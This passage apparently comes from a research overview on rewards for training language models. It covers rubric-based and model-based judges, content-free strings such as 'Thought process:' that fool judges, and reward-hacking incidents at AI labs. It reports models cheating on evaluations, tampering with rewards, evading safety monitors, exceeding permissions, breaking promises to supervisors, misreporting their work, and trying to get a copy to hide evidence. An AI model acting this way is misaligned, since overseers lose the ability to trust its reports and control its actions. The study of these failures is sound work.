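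| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the bare score, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

The finer details of the rubrics mattered less. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, and leaving out the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering more criteria therefore seems to have helped more than weighting them carefully, although the pitfalls may have made no difference because the model that wrote them wrote poor ones.

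Gupta and Joshi report that a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but produced better policies when used as the reward in training. This fits the earlier finding by Razin and colleagues that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works for training.

Rubrics can also help where a verifier exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which checking only the final answer would miss. It also describes a mixture, with verifiers for closed problems and rubrics for open ones, that did better than either alone.

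### Changing the rubric during training

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In a small-scale example of overoptimization, Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories that satisfied a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

They therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counted for 0.5 and each of the others for 0.125.

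The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B. For each criterion, the judge compared every pair of stories in a group of eight, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria needs 364 comparisons for one prompt.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 preferred the trained model's story in 59% to 69% of comparisons. Because none of these judges was used in training, this is stronger evidence than a test with the training judge, but the annotators did not compare the trained model's stories with those of a model trained on a fixed rubric.

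On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, training on absolute scores from a fixed rubric gave a win rate of 57.5% against the starting model. Comparing pairs under a fixed rubric gave 69.6%, and adding the criteria gradually raised this to 73.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing pairs. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually contributed more than comparing pairs. Absolute scores improved the model by 8.3% with a fixed rubric and 13.4% with a gradual one, and comparing pairs under the gradual rubric gave 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to score in isolation, so comparisons add less.

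Other groups already train models on rubrics for research reports and plans, where a single final score covers many earlier decisions. Motwani and colleagues propose adding the criteria in stages, so that the policy would learn first to gather sources, then to synthesise them, and finally to write the whole report. They haven't tested this. Their method also depends on criteria written in advance, so it can change which criteria are emphasised during training but can't correct a bad one.

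### Models that grade themselves

Self-grading is less stable when nobody supplies criteria. In one common method, the policy answers a question many times and its most frequent answer becomes the label. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of these labels but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of one run.

The two figures can differ because wrong answers vary. Suppose three of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The label is then wrong, so three rollouts wrongly get a reward and the correct one wrongly gets zero. But the other six still correctly get zero.

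Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, though contamination makes that model's scores hard to trust. In one study, every self-generated reward eventually collapsed when the training sets were larger, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. As the model's answers become more alike, more of the wrong ones probably match a wrong majority and are rewarded.

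A little outside information can prevent this collapse. In one study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped it, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

In the stories experiment, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps, perhaps because people had written the criteria. Freezing the judge isn't enough by itself to prevent the model from exploiting it. In another experiment, the reward was the model's certainty about its own answers. The model had exploited a frozen scorer by about step 100, but it did not exploit a scorer that changed with it for 150 steps.

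### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked them to judge whether the response matched the reference. They submitted ten responses with no content, including a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". The table shows how often the models accepted these responses across five sets of reasoning questions, and how accurately they judged ordinary responses on a public benchmark.

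| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' own 7B judge | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

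The commercial and general-purpose judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. But accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict the problem. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were almost equally accurate, yet Qwen accepted empty responses more than four times as often.

The researchers discovered the flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained model was tested on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

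Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this idea, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero when the question was hidden. But on more general questions, the share fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question to assess an open-ended answer.

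Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the 72B judge's average to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Training the judge worked much better. The researchers cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. This judge rejected almost all empty responses, but the researchers didn't use it to train a policy.

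Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure with a yes-or-no judge on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds. In most of the collapsed runs, the model settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Training the judge further on the phrases it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

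### Do more judges help?

Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

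effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

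People disagreed a lot on one-third of the items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a task of choosing the better of two responses. Kohli didn't use the panel as a training reward. If a policy were trained against such a panel, a response that fooled one judge would probably fool several others, as the empty phrases did.

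### When the rubric is wrong

A more accurate judge can't repair a rubric that leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training on medical rubrics with judges of different strength. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, when other judges compared whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric left out.

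Evaluating with a different judge isn't complete protection either. In another study, policies exploited judges of every size that gave a verdict without reasoning first. With judges that did reason, the policy learned responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check the results, and it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Human comparisons, like those for the story-writing model, are therefore still valuable.

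### Can the effects spread beyond the graded tasks?

In 2026, OpenAI tested whether good behaviour learned on a few tasks would carry over to others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company mixed a small share of special conversations into its ordinary reinforcement learning. The conversations covered subjects such as health, law and engineering, and OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, admitting uncertainty and concern for people's well-being.

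The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which measured deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and the handling of health questions, among other things. Training only on health conversations improved results on other topics, and training without health or science data improved results on health. The trained model also held up better against hostile prompts and later training on harmful examples.

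If each benchmark were an independent coin toss, 44 or more improvements would happen less than once in a million tries. But the benchmarks are far from independent because many measure related traits, and the count ignores the size of the improvements. OpenAI also ran the tests on its own model. The result is still good evidence that a reward can affect behaviour well beyond the tasks it grades. The Decoder points out that bad behaviour can spread in the same way, so what a policy learns from a flawed judge may also affect its behaviour outside the graded tasks.

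### Is judging easier than producing?

Using a model as its own judge makes sense only if the model can recognise better work than it usually produces. The argument that it can is that ranking a few texts is easier than searching a huge space of possible texts for a good one. For example, a reader can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either.

Motwani and colleagues define a gap between a model's ability to pick good responses and its ability to generate them. A model has this gap if, for some number N, the response it picks from N of its own is better on average than a single response. They tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using GPT-5.2 to measure quality, and found the gap in both, starting from N = 2. The gap grew with N and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

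A model can have the gap under this definition and still be a very poor judge. If quality is normally distributed and a judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with it, the judge's pick from eight responses will, on average, be 0.14 standard deviations above the mean.

The results of training are better evidence. Before training, Qwen3-4B's stories beat Qwen3-8B's in 12.1% of comparisons and Qwen3-14B's in 1.8%. After training with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, Qwen3-4B won 40.0% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B and 27.9% against Qwen3-14B. A policy can therefore write much better than its judge, at least according to GPT-5.2, which compared the stories.

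Judging an answer seems to be no easier than producing one when both take the same knowledge. A model that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't reliably tell which of two answers recommends it. Mistakes also become harder to spot as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model producing them became stronger. At 17%, the judge's Youden's J can't exceed 0.17, even if it accepts every correct answer. Kohli cites a related theorem that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels the evaluation requires.

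The judge's ability therefore limits the trained model, but the limit depends on which differences the judge can recognise, not on how well it can write. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. High accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee success, since the judge in the failed "Thought Process:" run scored 94.3% on them.

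Outside information can partly make up for a weaker judge. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the size of the judge, the trained models scored between 22.0% and 25.4% if the judge had no rubric and between 25.0% and 27.9% if it had one. Models trained with the least effective judge and a rubric therefore did about as well as those trained with the best judge and no rubric. The information used to write the rubric also mattered. Rubrics that six different models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. With rubrics from one of those models, o3-mini, the score rose from 32.4% to 35.9% when o3-mini was given the reference answers. Switching from o3-mini to any of the other models did not raise the score as much.

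## What has reward hacking cost frontier developers?

Reward hacking has left at least one leading model without a reliable measurement, and Anthropic has lost days of training and spent weeks on repairs because of it. Experiments also show that a model trained on tasks where it can cheat for reward may go on to misbehave well outside those tasks. None of this has visibly stopped models from becoming more capable. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, mainly over containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment where it is trained or tested.

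### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task disallows.

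| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five tasks. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

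METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Cheating therefore made METR's independent evaluation depend more on OpenAI's own figures.

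This is good evidence that cheating can ruin a measurement, but weaker evidence about reward design. METR observed the cheating in an evaluation, not in training, and did not trace it to a particular reward. It also believes the prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat.

### Training on rewards that a model can cheat

Anthropic deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on hackable rewards to find out how they would affect it. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used 80 environments from Anthropic's training runs. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during real training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

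The researchers then tested the model in simulations, some based on real security incidents from the summer of 2026. The model attacked simulated systems outside its task to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader or a high score to gain, and otherwise seemed well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. But because the misbehaviour was limited, ordinary alignment evaluations showed little wrong, which made the problem hard to detect.

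The experiment had a much higher share of faulty rewards than normal training. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports problems in just over 10% of the environments in its production mix, including broken tasks as well as hackable rewards. The comparison with the starting model measures the effect of the whole extra training run, so isolating the effect of the faulty rewards requires a second run on repaired versions of the same environments.

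Anthropic concludes that reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. It suspects that remaining faults in its environments contributed to its own incidents that summer, but it does not believe cheating in training was the only cause.

### Does reinforcement learning teach a model to please its grader?

A model can learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even if the grader is accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one trying to do what they want.

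The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set showed a model acting on the preferences. If each copy adopted the style it associated with the grader, the difference between the copies measured how far the grader's wishes outweighed the users'.

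They applied this to four checkpoints without safety training from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as training went on. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training.

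Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though finishing the task required using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

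The late checkpoint broke its promise only slightly more often after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect and made the model keep its word. Developers could therefore probably have obtained honest behaviour in this test by instilling that belief, but the behaviour might disappear if the model stopped holding it.

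Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable unit tests. This training made both models more reward-seeking, but by very different amounts. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

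The evidence from o3 covers one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. It is also better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about faulty rewards. An accurate grader gives the same score to a model that optimises for the grader's approval and a model that optimises for doing the job well, so fixing the grader removes chances to cheat but does not favour the second model.

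Developers have several partial remedies. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that a shortcut is acceptable, so that the model isn't disobeying when it takes it. According to Højmark and colleagues, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on open reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, and that inoculation prompting partly reduced the harm. They also cite later work in which the method still led to unwanted behaviour. Anthropic reports that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. Qi and colleagues recommend checking environments for loopholes and also monitoring training, because they expect some reward hacking to occur despite the checks.

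### Which delays came from rewards?

Anthropic has described one delay that reward hacking clearly caused. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before resuming training.

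A larger problem followed in the spring, when Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

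The table lists these and the later delays, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Developer and time | What stopped | How long | Main reason | Connection to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Training progress on Mythos Preview | 3 days discarded | Reward hacking | Direct |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments and unreliable software | Large, but not the only reason |
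| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Containment and monitoring | Indirect |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | Containment and monitoring | Indirect |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access | None stated |

During its summer pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect dangerous actions in higher-risk environments, and had to design it so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. A safety check that affects training can become part of the reward, and the model can then learn to exploit it.

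Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their problems. But most of the changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern isolation, network access and monitoring. OpenAI discusses reward hacking as part of its alignment research, which includes plans to improve reward models and reduce exploitation of graders.

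OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts' estimates that investigating the July security incident took $4 million to $15 million of compute. Unsafe behaviour is expensive by these figures, but they don't measure how much of the expense better rewards would have avoided.

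OpenAI has also said that the summer pause did not stop all its research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. During the September pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed those they found before restarting training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October, with internet access blocked. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training restarted 11 days after the pause began.

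### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but worse at staying within the limits users set and at describing honestly what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. A reward could produce this trade-off if, for example, an agent earned 1 for finishing a hard task and lost P whenever a monitor flagged it for exceeding its permissions.

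- If it keeps trying within its limits, it succeeds 5% of the time and the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.05 − 0.1P.
- If it exceeds its limits, it succeeds 50% of the time and the monitor catches it 50% of the time. Its average reward is 0.5 − 0.5P.
- If it gives up, it earns 0.

Exceeding the limits has the highest average reward if the penalty is below 1, and giving up does if it is above 1. No penalty makes it best to keep trying within the limits. With a better monitor that caught 95% of violations and raised false alarms only 1% of the time, any penalty between about 0.5 and 5 would make that the best choice.

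OpenAI has not said that its reward had this fault. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company is still investigating the cause and plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This suggests OpenAI expects better rewards to be part of the solution, though the original problem could have come from the tasks, the training data or something else. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI considers the cancellation separate from the September training pause.

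### Did models keep improving?

OpenAI continued to make progress in the first half of 2026 despite reward hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. No developer has published an estimate of how much faster its models would have improved with fewer faulty rewards.

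It is hard to judge the cost of a recent pause from new releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the time it described its summer measures, but the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that the model had probably finished training some time before, so any effect of the pause would appear in later models. The commentary also suggests that pausing the higher-risk training environments cost Anthropic much more than pausing its cybersecurity evaluations.

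Some behaviour has improved too. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

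In the same assessment, however, Anthropic found no single root cause in training for one fault, a tendency to explain away evidence that a system was real. The fault did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments that teach good behaviour made it less common, so changing which behaviour is rewarded can help even when faulty rewards did not cause the problem.

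Less visible misbehaviour could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, partly because OpenAI had recorded attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

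Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss some reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites a finding that only 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

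## Is reward design or something else the main limit on gains today?

The base model and the training tasks seem to limit gains at least as much as the reward does when a program can check the answers, but the reward is more likely to be the main limit when no program can. More compute raises a model's score along a fairly predictable curve, which usually flattens at a level that depends on the model, the tasks and even the training software. Nobody appears to have varied all of these in one experiment, so any ranking has to combine studies that each varied one or two.

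### What more compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. The table gives three invented recipes that all start at a success rate of 0.2, with compute measured in multiples of the first recipe's midpoint.

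| Recipe | 1× | 4× | 16× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 0.6, B = 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling 0.6, B = 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling 0.7, B = 1, midpoint four times as late | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With the first recipe, the first quadrupling of compute adds 12 points, the second adds about 6, and all further compute adds only 2 more. The third recipe looks worst at the two smaller budgets but has the highest ceiling, so a developer who compared the recipes in short runs would choose the wrong one for a long run.

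Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments. Most trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and took up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, and the curve closely predicted the rest.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
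| Newer formulas than DAPO's for turning advantages into updates | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger base model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing new rollouts while training continues | Faster |
| Different normalisation of advantages | Little change |
| Penalty for long responses | Mainly speed |

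The first row matters most for the debate about rewards. One program generates the rollouts and another trains the model on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. Reducing the mismatches raised the ceiling by 9 points with the same reward, base model and problems. A plateau that looks like the limit of a reward may therefore come from numerical error.

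The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear-cut than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, nearly every version reached a similar ceiling, and the versions differed mainly in speed. Undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the fix helped a larger one. Across three repeated runs, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction.

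*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sorts the choices differently, listing data, verifier quality and the model's coverage among those that can move the ceiling, and precision and the update formula among those that mostly change efficiency. Both accounts can be right, because a serious enough fault in any component can stop learning early, but once developers have fixed it, further improvements to that component may only save time.

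These experiments barely tested reward design. The reward always came from an automatic correctness check, the only variation was the length penalty, and Khatri and colleagues left dense rewards to future work. Their curve shows what compute can achieve with a given reward, but not whether a better reward would raise the ceiling.

### Do the curves hold up?

Later tests support using the curve for short-range forecasts more than for estimating the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted the curve, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

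They also fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the line and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while a run trained on mathematics and code flattened like the S-curve. A short run is therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

Another test asked how best to spend a fixed number of rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They split the budget into three factors:

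total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. The researchers tried groups as large as 2,048 rollouts, but these never beat groups of 512. On easy problems, larger groups mostly made the model more reliable, and on hard ones they helped it find rare successes.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues expected the levelling off because the base model and the set of problems stayed the same. They compare it to supervised learning, where a larger model stops helping unless it also gets more data. This is fairly direct evidence that extra sampling can't substitute indefinitely for better tasks or a better starting model. But the reward was pass-or-fail throughout, so these runs don't show whether partial credit would have made the larger groups useful.

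### How much does the base model decide?

Chess lets researchers vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together using little compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

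The researchers compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot, so more reinforcement learning did not let weakly pretrained models catch up. Models that had seen more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84.

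This link is stronger than the theory of coverage requires. In these experiments, a model that predicted text better was nearly always a better starting point, although Chen and colleagues had shown that this isn't always true.

For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model wasted compute, but a well-pretrained model gained more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

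A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. Shen and colleagues took copies of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the later copies improved faster and reached higher scores. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that a larger base model exceeded the final performance of their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

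In all of these experiments, a better base model improved results while the reward stayed the same. But the experiments don't show that the same effort spent on the reward would have achieved less. The models in the chess study were also tiny by current standards, and a chess puzzle has one correct solution, which makes it unusually easy to reward.

### How many bits does a reward carry?

Another argument concerns how little a model can learn from a single score. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

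H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. At a success rate of 50%, each rollout carries 1 bit, which is the maximum. At 1%, nearly every rollout fails, as expected, and the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. The figure is the same at 99%, when nearly every rollout succeeds.

These amounts are tiny compared with the size of a model. If NVIDIA had used only pass-or-fail rewards for Nemotron 3 Super, the rewards from 1.2 million rollouts would have carried at most 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes.

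In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that each token of text offers a model about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens on a reasoning problem, or a million on a long agent task, before it receives a single bit. By these figures, pretraining offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does.

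Ord suspects that this shortage will make models narrower. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in the areas developers choose, but pretraining also produced many abilities nobody had planned. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

He also concedes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. The exact wording of a hasty web comment contains many bits of information but is almost useless, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

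The main reply to Ord is that a few bits are enough if the base model already has the skill. Suppose a model has eight equally likely approaches to a type of problem, and only one works. Three bits are enough to identify that one, however many bits it took to learn all eight in pretraining.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning often works like this. They compared Qwen3-14B before and after training on mathematics, with 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. A language model helped identify the strategy behind each response. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, but after training it used binary search in all 16 responses.

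Only 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was missing from the base model's responses to the same question. Even those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

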